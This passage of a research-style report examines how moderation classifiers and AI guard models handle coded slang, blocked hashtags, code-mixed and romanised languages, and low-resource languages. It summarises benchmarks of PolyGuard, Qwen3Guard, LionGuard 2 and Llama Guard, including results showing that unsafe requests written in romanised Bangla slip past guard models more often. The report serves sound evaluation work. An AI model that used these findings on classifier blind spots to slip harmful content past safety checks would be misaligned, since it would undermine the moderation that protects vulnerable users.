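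The estimate will also go out of date. If 20 of the 30 harmful writers switch to another word while everyone else keeps using the original, the block will catch 10 harmful messages and 970 harmless ones. Writers who use the word as ordinary slang may be the last to change, because they don't know anyone is watching for it. The rule would then mostly punish people who weren't trying to evade it.

The more writers alter their words, the harder the text is for both readers and machines to understand. Alex Pearlman, a comedian and political commentator, told BBC News that he had started calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man", and that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant. So writers who want to reach strangers have a reason to keep their words recognisable. Two people in a private chat can agree on a code no one else understands, so evidence from public TikTok videos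 may understate how hard private messages are to classify.

### When platforms block self-harm hashtags

Hashtags help people with the same problem find one another, and those people can then support each other or encourage self-harm. Platforms usually block a hashtag to prevent the encouragement. In 2016, Chancellor and colleagues studied how Instagram users responded when it restricted terms connected with eating disorders. According to Zhao's summary, users adopted variations of the restricted words, and the communities that did so grew even stronger.

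The most committed members may have been the ones willing to learn new terms, and a community can look stronger after its casual members leave, so the study does not establish that the restrictions backfired. To find out whether blocking a hashtag causes harm, researchers would need to compare similar communities with and without a block, and follow the people who left as well as those who stayed. The study is also ten years old and covers only one platform.

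Blocking can also make these posts harder to find for people who want to help. Klug and colleagues cite 2018 research by Gerrard on people who avoided moderation by posting material that promotes eating disorders without hashtags. A researcher or moderator who monitors a list of hashtags would miss those posts, and might mistake a fall in tagged posts for a fall in harm.

According to Hughes and colleagues, some common abbreviations for self-harm and eating disorders come from content warnings, which help vulnerable readers avoid a subject. Blocking such an abbreviation also removes the warning, and people who still want to discuss the subject may post without one. Hughes and colleagues also argue that banning all mention of death, trauma and eating disorders makes it harder for people in crisis to reach out to others. They support this argument with examples of language but don't measure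 how many people lose help this way.

TikTok responds to searches for some coded terms with a helpline message. The message does little harm to someone who searched as a joke, and it may help someone who was serious. A platform can therefore show it even when most searches for a term are harmless, although such a term would be a poor basis for removing posts or suspending accounts. One drawback is that the message replaced the videos in the searches that Klug's team ran, so anyone looking for people who had recovered would not have found them that way.

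## Mixed languages and mixed scripts

Bilingual teenagers can confuse a classifier without disguising their words. Many mix two languages in one sentence and type both in Latin letters, even when one is normally written in another script. A Hindi speaker might text a friend "yaar tum late ho, bus chali gayi", which means "mate, you're late, the bus has gone". The message is harmless, but a classifier trained mostly on English could get it wrong at several points.

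### One harmless message, step by step

Some systems begin by identifying the language of each word. In this message, "late" and "bus" are English and the other five words are Hindi. But "bus" is also a common spelling of a Hindi word for "just" or "enough", and "ho", which means "are" here, is an insult for a woman in English slang. *PHINC* (2020), which presents a collection of translated posts in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), gives "is", "me" and "to" as other words that could belong to either language. For *Humor Detection in English-Hindi Code-Mixed Social Media Content* (2018), annotators settled such cases by reading the rest of the tweet, which a program that looks up one word at a time can't do.

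Srivastava and Singh (2021), in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*, ran five language identifiers on a Hinglish post that begins "bus office me hn". Three labelled "bus" English, matching the human label, and the other two labelled it Indonesian and Latin. The phrase probably means "I'm just at the office", in which case "bus" is the Hindi word for "just" and all six labels would be wrong.

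Identifying the language of a whole message is easier, but the message about the bus would also be valid Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts but very hard in Latin letters, where neither has a standard spelling. In *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) worked on 20 South Asian languages typed this way. They generated training text with realistic spelling variation, and a simple classifier trained only on this text reached an F1 of 85.4%, compared with the previous best published score of 74.7%.

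The next step is tokenisation, which splits the message into units from the model's fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser built mainly on English would keep "late" and "bus" whole, but it might split "chali" into "cha" and "li", and "gayi", which means "gone", into "gay" and "i". Another teenager might write "gai" or "gyi", which would split differently, so what the model learns about one spelling may not carry over to another. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this variation as a complication for tokenisers.

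Finally, the model turns the units into a score. Dixon's team found that "gay" was heavily over-represented in toxic training comments, and "ho" probably is too. A small English classifier could therefore score a message about a missed bus as abuse. It could just as easily miss a Hindi insult in Latin letters, because the insult may break into fragments that never appeared in its harmful examples. Large language models were trained on much more Hinglish and would probably understand the bus message, but they are too slow and expensive to check every chat.

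Classifiers can also rely too heavily on familiar English words in a mixed sentence. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes a test by Yadav and colleagues in which the best model classified only 54% of 100 Hinglish YouTube comments correctly. It made mistakes on statements containing words such as "rape" and "sex". If a classifier can't interpret the Hindi around such a word, it can't distinguish a threat from a comment that condemns one.

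### Measuring how mixed a text is

Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, introduced the code-mixing index to compare collections of text:

code-mixing index = 100 × (1 − words in the main language / all language-specific words)

The count leaves out names, emojis and anything else that belongs to no particular language. Five of the seven words in the bus message are Hindi, so its index is 100 × (1 − 5/7) = 29. A message in one language scores 0 and an even mixture of two languages scores 50. In Das and Gambäck's Bengali-English Facebook chats, 79% of the messages were not mixed, and the rest had an average index of 24.

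The index ignores word order, so the nonsensical "gayi bus ho tum chali late yaar" also scores 29. A later version adds the number of times the language changes, which is four in the original message. Neither version considers spelling, script or meaning, so replacing "late" with an English insult would leave both scores the same.

The index also depends on the language labels, which are often wrong. If an identifier labels "ho" as English, the index rises to 43, and if it labels every word as English, as one of the five identifiers did, the index falls to 0. People also disagree about how mixed a sentence is. When Srivastava and Singh asked three bilingual people to rate ten sentences from 0 to 10, one sentence with an index of 0 got ratings of 0, 1 and 9. The index can help a platform check whether its test data is about as mixed as its real traffic, but it is a poor guide to which messages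 a classifier will get wrong.

### Why bilingual teenagers switch

People often switch languages because a word comes to mind faster in one or has no good equivalent in the other. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) reviews research on written switching and lists emphasis, humour, solidarity and choosing an audience as further reasons. In one study it covers, people in online chats switched between Cypriot and Standard Greek to present different identities within a single conversation. A teenager who jokes with cousins in Hindi and then answers a classmate in English may be doing much the same.

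*The Who in Code-Switching* (2022) adds that people switch languages to express feelings, and sometimes to distance themselves from emotional events. This could matter for detecting self-harm, because a teenager may describe the most painful part of a story in whichever language feels more distant. A classifier that handles only the other language would miss that part.

There is less evidence on switching languages for privacy. *Pragmatic Functions of English/Setswana Code-Switching in WhatsApp Groups of a Communication Class* compares messages from two classes' WhatsApp groups with what 20 students said in discussions. The two sources matched on clarification, emphasis, humour and cultural identity, but not on exclusion, which means switching to keep somebody out of the conversation. Exclusion may be hard to find in a class group because everyone can usually read both languages. *Beyond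 Bilingual* notes that nearly all the written data in earlier studies comes from public or semi-public platforms, but much bullying and grooming happens in private chats, where a teenager might switch so that a parent looking over their shoulder can't follow.

Most of these motives are innocent, so a platform shouldn't treat switching as suspicious in itself. It also can't ask bilingual teenagers to stop, since many of them just talk this way.

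### The same content in English and in a Tamil-English mix

Measuring how language mixing affects a classifier requires comparing messages that differ only in the mixing. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan made this comparison in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (June 2026), using 7,838 existing English texts about 34 identity groups. Language models had written the texts, and people had labelled them as hateful or not. The researchers automatically generated a Tamil-English version and an all-Tamil version of each text. After checking 500 pairs by hand, they removed about a quarter of the generated texts, leaving 3,017 for the test.

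The researchers trained the main classifier, a fairly old multilingual model called mBERT, on the English texts only. The system allowed texts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to a person for review. The researchers chose these thresholds on English texts to minimize reviews while allowing no more than 5% of hateful texts and flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones.

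Mixing in Tamil changed the system's action for 26.5% of the texts. The published rates imply roughly these outcomes:

| Action | Harmless, English | Harmless, mixed | Hateful, English | Hateful, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 77% | 50% | 4% | 1% |
| Sent to review | 16% | 40% | 11% | 19% |
| Flagged | 7% | 10% | 85% | 80% |

The system clearly handled harmless texts worse when they mixed languages. It allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged it with the word order changed and one Tamil word added. Across all test texts, the share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7% with mixing. About half of the test texts were hateful, but nearly all messages on a real platform are harmless, so closer to 40% of mixed messages would go to review there.

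The system also allowed less hate in mixed text. It allowed only texts that scored below 0.031, so the classifier had to be almost certain that a text was harmless, and unfamiliar words made it less certain about all texts, whether or not they were harmful. The lower miss rate is not evidence that it classified mixed text more accurately. With a single threshold of 0.80, the same scores would give a miss rate of about 20% for mixed texts and 15% for English ones, and the false-positive rate would still be higher for mixed texts. Whether mixing causes more missed hate therefore depends partly on where the platform sets its threshold.

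The classifier had even more trouble with the all-Tamil texts and sent 64% of them to review. The team also tried two other classifiers without further training. MetaHateBERT changed its action for 61% of the texts when they were mixed, and its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 44%. HateBERT sent every text to review, so its action never changed.

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested a safeguard that sends a text to review whenever its English and mixed versions lead to different actions. With this safeguard, the share of mixed hateful texts that were allowed fell to 0.3% and the share of harmless ones that were flagged fell to 4.6%, but the review rate rose to 35.5%. A real message arrives in only one version, so a platform would first have to translate it, a step the study didn't test. The study also didn't test large language models, and its texts were generated by a program to imitate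 how Tamil speakers mix languages. The results are good evidence that mixing alone can change a decision, but the 26.5% figure is not an estimate for real chats.

### Changing the script and changing the words

Language mixing and romanisation usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one causes errors. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated them by putting 2,049 test chatbot requests into three forms: Bangla script, Bangla in Latin letters, and Bangla with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Six language models then judged how safe each request was.

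On average, the models classified 47% of the unsafe requests as safe in Bangla script, 49% in the mixed form and 63% in Latin letters. Changing the letters therefore raised the miss rate much more than changing the words. Among guard models, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 33% in Bangla script to 60% in Latin letters, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly, from 57% to 52%.

These models mostly missed harm, whereas the Tamil-English system mostly flagged more text. One likely reason is that the six language models picked a label directly. A model that fails to interpret a request may label it "safe" because it detects nothing harmful. The Tamil-English system allowed only texts scoring below 0.031, so it blocked uncertain cases.

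Kabir and colleagues also trained a model with 237 million parameters on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of unsafe requests in each. That is impressive for such a small model, but it would probably miss more in real chats. More than 80% of the safe test requests were product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer-service questions with templates, so the model could do well by recognising complaints about shopping. The researchers also used one program to romanise both the training and the test requests, and its spelling is presumably more consistent than that of teenagers.

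In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models judged romanised Urdu and mixed Urdu-English more consistently than Urdu script, possibly because romanised text shares more tokens with English. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, though. The evidence also comes from one dataset for each kind of text, and the mixed-language dataset is labelled for emotion, not harm.

### A classifier built for Singapore

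Singaporeans mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and their local English, Singlish, has plenty of its own slang. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for this mixture and uses in its own services.

The training set has only 26,207 texts. About 78% are comments from local forums and Reddit communities. Another 8% are local comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and the rest come from public English datasets. Language models labelled the texts. The team compared six models with six human annotators, picked the three that agreed best with the humans, and kept only texts on which all three models agreed. Using models for labelling saves a lot of money, but keeping only the texts they agree on removes the ambiguous messages that a classifier most needs to learn from.

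LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network then uses these numbers to score six kinds of harm, some with two levels of severity, and to decide whether the text is unsafe overall. The team trained only the small network. Training takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, so an agency could retrain the network every week if it had new labels.

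The table compares its F1 scores with those of general moderation systems. The Singlish and Tamil texts come from RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, and the English texts come from a test set that OpenAI released.

| System | Singlish | Tamil | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | – | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 70.6 |
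| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 55.2 | 47.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 2 leads by a wide margin on Singlish. It also did best on the Chinese and Malay texts, with scores of 78.4 and 87.8, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. Some of this lead comes from the fact that several members of its team also created RabakBench, with the same definitions of harm that they used to train LionGuard 2. The other systems follow different definitions, and the team compared them all at a threshold of 0.5, which may not suit each of them. F1 scores also don't show how many harmless messages each system flagged.

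The team's experiments with training data are more convincing because they hold everything else constant. The classifier averaged 80.3 when trained only on local comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both, so nearly all of the benefit came from the local comments.

Tamil is LionGuard 2's main weak spot. Tan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by having GPT-4o-mini translate the Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, but adding these translations to the training data cut the score on RabakBench's Tamil texts to 23.1, from 50.9 with Singlish alone. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had softened the abuse or misunderstood it. LionGuard 2 also depends on an embedding model from OpenAI. With the five alternatives they tried, the classifier scored between 45 and 64 on Singlish, so it might lose much of its advantage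 if OpenAI withdrew the model.

### Which mixtures have data

Bohra and colleagues published an early collection of Hindi-English hate speech in 2018. It has 4,567 tweets, 1,656 of them hateful, according to *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), which still used it to test models. A 16-year-old in 2026 was about eight when people wrote those tweets. Srivastava and Singh examined it along with nine other Hinglish collections and found posts in it that were barely readable or hardly mixed the two languages. Six of the ten collections had fewer than 5,000 examples, and Bohra's was the only one about hate speech.

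Researchers have studied Hinglish more than most language mixtures. Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, surveyed 1,451 papers and found that most concern English mixed with Chinese or with a language of India, while African pairs are rare. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, list newer collections that mix English with Tamil, Kannada, Malayalam, Bengali and Marathi. Most of the mixtures researchers study include English, so teenagers who mix Swahili with another African language in Nairobi, or Arabic with French in Brussels, get less attention.

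Much of the work these surveys cover concerns speech recognition, translation or sentiment, so the data available for a language pair may not include examples of harm. A developer may find thousands of mixed-language film reviews but no examples of bullying.

### Translating, converting, generating or collecting

The quickest remedy is to translate mixed messages into English and use an English classifier. This may be good enough for an open threat, but it loses tone. If the translation of the bus message drops "yaar" ("mate"), the rest sounds more like a telling-off than a message from a friend. Teenagers' insults depend heavily on humour and sarcasm, which *Neither Here Nor There* left out of its tests because earlier work had found that translation often fails to preserve them.

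A platform can instead convert the Hindi words to Devanagari, the script used in most Hindi training text. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) describes a system that checks each word against Hindi and English dictionaries, corrects its spelling and then converts it if it is Hindi. In the bus message, this would stop "ho" and "gayi" from looking like English words, if the system labelled them correctly. Automatic conversion can work nearly as well as conversion by hand. Mazumder and Anil cite a study of sentiment in romanised Arabic where the F1 was 76% after automatic conversion and 78% after conversion by hand.

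Conversion loses information that teenagers put into their spelling. "Yaaaar" is a groan, but correcting the spelling reduces it to plain "yaar". The program also has to guess what abbreviations mean. *Joining Hands* (2017) points out that "pt" could stand for "put", "pit", "pat", "pot" or "pet". *LipiMix* (2026) reports that existing converters for Nepali are designed for formal romanised text and handle casual messages that include English poorly. *LipiMix* provides a converter for such messages, but many other languages still lack one.

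Synthetic mixed-language text is easy to generate for almost any language pair, but its quality varies. In 2023 tests that Mazumder and Anil review, ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish but poor English-Tamil. Newer models are probably better, though Sheth and colleagues report that people found only 60–65% of generated mixed text acceptable. Training on a smaller, filtered set can help, but no automatic score is reliable enough to filter by. A program can switch languages wherever the grammar allows, so generated text also tends to lose the reasons a teenager might switch, such as to deliver a punchline.

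Natural messages preserve all of this, and they improved models more than synthetic text did in research that Mazumder and Anil cite. The gain can be small, though. In another study they review, a classifier trained on separate Hindi and English hate speech reached an F1 of 0.60 on Hinglish, and adding mixed examples raised it only to 0.63. Natural text is also slow to collect, because researchers need consent and annotators who know both languages and the current slang. It starts to go out of date immediately.

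A platform that can collect only a few thousand natural messages should probably keep many of them for testing. It should also calculate error rates for mixed messages separately. Suppose that 21% of messages are mixed, as in Das and Gambäck's Facebook chats, and that the false-positive rate is 5% for ordinary messages and 15% for mixed ones. Teenagers who mix languages would have their harmless mixed messages flagged three times as often as ordinary messages, but the overall rate would be about 7%, which looks tolerable.

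## Languages with little training data

A platform can measure its errors on mixed-language messages only if people have labelled enough of them, and most languages have too few labelled messages of any kind. Researchers call these languages "low-resource", but many have plenty of speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) classes Kiswahili and Tamil as low-resource, although each has about 80 million speakers.

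### How the shortage arises

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) describe in *AfriHate* how hard it is to build even a modest collection. They wanted tweets in 15 African languages, but Twitter's search interface supported only two of them, Amharic and Tigrinya, so they searched by location, hashtag and keyword instead. To find keywords, they asked native speakers for abusive words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. People in one place often speak several languages, so the team also needed a program to identify the language of each tweet. Existing programs were inaccurate on African social media posts, so the team had to train its own.

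The usual crowdwork sites have no annotators for these languages, so the team recruited and trained between three and eleven native speakers per language to label the data.

Even searches for abusive words returned mostly harmless tweets in some languages. In Hausa, one reason was that a keyword's meaning can depend on region. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a word list will either flag friendly uses in the north or miss insults in the south.

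The Yoruba collection contained only 150 hateful tweets and the isiZulu one 147. A model trained on the Yoruba tweets alone had an F1 of 7% on hateful tweets, while the same kind of model trained on the isiZulu tweets had 69%. A collection this small can be enough to train a model, but a developer can't count on it. The scores are also imprecise because the hateful tweets used for testing came from the same small collections.

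The labels were still worth collecting, because a fairly small model trained on all 15 languages together had an average macro F1 of 74, while GPT-4o, given 20 labelled examples in its prompt, averaged 68. The trained model's lead was largest in isiXhosa, where it scored 82 and GPT-4o scored 58. In Yoruba, GPT-4o scored 71 and the trained model 59, because GPT-4o was much better at recognising hate. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Chatbots' safeguards also tend to be weaker in languages with little training data.

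### What a translation leaves out

Translating labelled English examples is much cheaper than collecting local ones. But "friend" is unlikely to appear as an insult in English data, whereas its Hausa equivalent, "aboki", can be one. Translating harmless English sentences that contain "friend" may therefore teach the classifier that "aboki" is always harmless.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, used language models to translate 655 English sentence templates into Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The templates came from HateCheck, the set of test sentences written to expose classifiers' mistakes. Native speakers then corrected the translations. In Indonesian, they replaced overly literal phrases, removed slurs that didn't fit and made the tone more natural. Other native speakers checked 16,415 of the finished sentences and still found about 5% nonsensical.

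Translated tests also leave out any group that the English examples never mention. Ng's team asked local experts which groups the tests should cover, and the experts consulted each country's laws. This added vulnerable workers in Thailand, and people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Models generally recognised hate against these groups less reliably than hate based on religion or ethnicity.

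Having a model write local-sounding sentences from scratch didn't solve the problem either. A model built for South-East Asian languages produced 19,802 casual test sentences. Native speakers checked 100 in each language and accepted 80 in Vietnamese but only 61 in Tagalog. Such sentences could be useful as rough drafts, but a classifier trained on them unchecked would learn from many bad examples.

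Ng and colleagues tested 12 language models on the corrected translations. The average F1 was highest in Vietnamese (78), which the paper's introduction describes as a weak language, followed by Indonesian (74), Thai (71) and Tagalog (67). OpenAI's o3 did best in all four, with 89 in Indonesian and 80 in Thai. Models often flagged people who quoted hate to condemn it, and they did poorly on sentences that negate a hateful statement. The tests leave out sentences that mix Tagalog with English, which are common online, so real Tagalog chat may be even harder to classify.

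Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned nine of the models on about 44,000 existing labelled texts, with at most 5,000 from each collection. This raised the average in Tagalog from 64 to 71 but lowered it in Indonesian from 71 to 70, where two of the models lost about 10 points. They suspect the mix of labels is the cause, since only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with half of the Tagalog ones.

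### How PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard learned their languages

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for 17 languages. Its training set contains 1.91 million samples, each a request to a chatbot, usually with the reply. About 1.47 million come from an English safety dataset and its machine translations into the other 16 languages. The remaining 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots in many languages.

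The labels for the translated part also come from English. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o sorted the English samples into categories of harm, a third model settled disagreements, and the team copied those labels to every translation. People checked only 50 samples per language. They gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and their majority label for a translation nearly always matched the one for its English original. The translations therefore seem to have preserved whether a text was harmful. But individual annotators often disagreed about what was harmful, and the check didn't cover whether a local teenager would write such a sentence.

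One version of PolyGuard scored 75 on a group of multilingual benchmarks whether Kumar's team trained it on the translations, the real conversations or both. Many of those benchmarks are themselves translations, so they may fail to show the advantage of training on real text.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, including Thai but not the other three languages in *SEAHateCheck*, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard covers eight languages. The paper found gaps even for Polish, which has far more digital text than Hausa.

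Qwen (2025), the team behind the Chinese language models of that name, says its guard model Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages. Chinese and English make up 49% of its 1.19 million training samples, and 11 other languages account for another 47%. That leaves 4.6%, or about 55,000 samples, for the other 106 languages, an average of about 520 each. These samples are probably spread very unevenly, because the team translated its data into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119 languages, Qwen3Guard must rely on the underlying language model's earlier training.

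Language models also supplied most of the labels. Several Qwen models voted on each sample, and their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial samples, the team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any sample on which the two models disagreed was labelled controversial.

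A platform has to decide whether to flag messages that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", and this choice greatly affects the results. On one multilingual test of toxic requests, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 92 in English and 88 in Arabic when "controversial" counted as harmful, but 75 and 44 when it counted as safe. The higher scores don't show that the stricter setting is better, because the F1 for harmful texts doesn't count harmless texts that were correctly left unflagged.

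### Five systems in eleven languages

The audit by Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a word list, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. The English test sentences came from HateCheck, and those in the other ten languages came from *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022).

Native speakers wrote the sentences in *Multilingual HateCheck*, starting from the English ones. They could change whatever didn't work in their language, including slurs and idioms such as "murder that beat". The Arabic is Egyptian, and the Hindi is in Latin letters, which is how many people type it.

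For each language, Sabadin's team used 138 to 145 sentences of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or open insults, and 882 to 973 harmless look-alikes. The guard models classified at least 418 of the look-alikes in each language. The table shows each system's AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and the equivalent score for native speakers.

| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
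|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
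| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In the first nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger guard models. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, hardly better than the small one, so the gap between languages grew as the models improved. In Hindi, the toxicity classifier beat all three guard models, but its AUC of 0.64 is still poor.

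The amount of safety training data in each language doesn't explain this pattern. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, more than Italian's 2.7%, and Dutch has such a small share that Qwen's figures don't list it separately. Yet the larger Qwen3Guard scored as well in Dutch as in English. Dutch is closely related to English and German, so the model may transfer more from them. The form of the language could also matter. Machine translation normally produces formal Arabic and Hindi in Devanagari script, but the test sentences are in Egyptian Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard was trained on both languages and did just as badly, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by rewriting the same sentences in the other form.

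The error rates of the two larger guard models show what their weak ranking means for users.

| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
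| Hindi (Latin letters) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged less of everything in Hindi, including hate, so their false-positive rate was lowest in that language. A platform that checked only for false alarms would wrongly conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best. Sabadin and colleagues rightly warn platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

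The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it missed 54% of implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it also flagged more harmless sentences in Portuguese (58%, compared with 42% in French). A separate threshold for each language could even out these errors but couldn't make the classifier accurate, because its ranking of hateful and harmless sentences was close to random in both languages.

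The audit tested all three guard models on a task they weren't built for, since they are meant to judge requests to chatbots. It counted only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" answers as flags. If "controversial" answers had also counted, the small model would have flagged 78–85% of harmless look-alikes in every language except Hindi (68%). The models may also have seen some of the test sentences in training, because HateCheck has been public since 2021. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the results may understate the problem for speakers of Hausa or Quechua.

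### The native-speaker standard

An AUC of 0.8 might be excellent on very ambiguous sentences and poor on obvious ones. Sabadin's team therefore compared each system with the people who had checked the test sentences when they were written. People gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so the researchers calculated their balanced accuracy, as they did for the word list. With miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

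balanced accuracy = [(1 − m) + (1 − f)] / 2

This equals the AUC for yes-or-no answers. Given one random hateful sentence and one random harmless one, a person ranks them correctly if they flag only the hateful one, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − f). If they give both the same answer, the pair counts as half right. Adding the probability of a correct ranking to half the probability of a same answer gives the formula above.

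The comparison slightly favours the systems, because the AUC measures how well they rank content and isn't lowered if the platform sets a bad threshold. Even so, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language scored reliably below native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were the three guard models in French and PolyGuard in Dutch.

The French result mostly reflects the annotators, who labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful. Sabadin and colleagues think the French sentences are open to dispute, but when Röttger and colleagues reviewed disagreements across all ten languages, they found that most came from annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines. Matching such annotators is therefore weak evidence of good performance. The English standard of 0.99 is inflated, because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the intended answer.

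People also had guidelines containing the definition of hate speech used to decide the correct answers, and the guard models did not. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore come from different definitions of harm. But that can't easily explain why the same models did so much worse in Arabic and Hindi, where native speakers still scored 0.86 and 0.92. An earlier model that Röttger's team trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts also had its lowest scores in Hindi and Arabic.

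### Gaps that appear by chance

When researchers test a classifier in many languages, the gap between its best and worst error rates exaggerates the inequality between languages. Suppose that a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and that researchers test it on 100 messages in each. By chance, it might get 5 wrong in one language and 15 in another. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the expected gap between best and worst is 9.2 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

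A rough formula gives the same answer. If p is the true error rate and n the number of messages per language, then

expected gap ≈ c × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The square root is the typical random error in one language's measured rate, here 3 percentage points. The multiplier c depends on the number of languages. It is about 1.1 for two languages, which makes the expected gap 3.4 points, and about 3.1 for ten. Halving the gap takes four times as many messages, so with ten languages it is still 4.6 points at 400 messages per language.

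The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, fails for the gap between the best and worst language scores. It repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the gap, but the gap can never be negative, so the resulting range never included a true gap of zero in the team's simulations. Their alternative is to shuffle the results among the languages many times and see how large a gap chance alone produces. If several test sentences come from one template, researchers should move them as a group when shuffling, because a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

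By this test, the gaps in missed hate are larger than chance would produce. The larger Qwen3Guard's gap was 69 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance. Without Hindi, it was still 55 points, against 20. PolyGuard's gap was 39 points, against 13. But neither model's gap in false alarms was larger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that PolyGuard's false-alarm and miss rates are both highest in Arabic. The higher miss rate is well supported, but the false-alarm rate of 69% may be the highest only by chance.

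Sabadin and colleagues also calculate how many messages a fair test needs. If the error rate is 10% in the other languages, a test needs about 200 messages per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate, and about 800 for one with a 15% rate. These figures apply separately to harmful and harmless messages, and each message must be independent. The audit has too few independent examples of implicit hate, because they come from only about 20 templates per language.

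Finding harmful messages would take a platform the most work. If 1% of its messages are harmful, someone who speaks the language would have to label about 20,000 random messages to find 200 harmful ones. Searching for likely abuse is quicker, but it mostly finds kinds of harm that people already know to search for.

### Whether harmful acts translate better than harmful words

Sabadin and colleagues think developers should define harm by what a message does. Asking a child to keep a secret, demanding money and cutting somebody off from friends are recognisable in any language, though the words differ. The researchers cite a 2016 analysis by Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. Much of the grooming consisted of praise, small talk and personal questions, none of which would appear on a word list.

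They predict from this idea that a system that recognises acts should separate harm from harmless look-alikes well in every language it serves, and that its accuracy should vary less between languages. They acknowledge that their audit tests neither prediction, because none of the five systems works this way. They also found no public test set for grooming, coercion or scams that pairs harmful messages with harmless ones using similar words.

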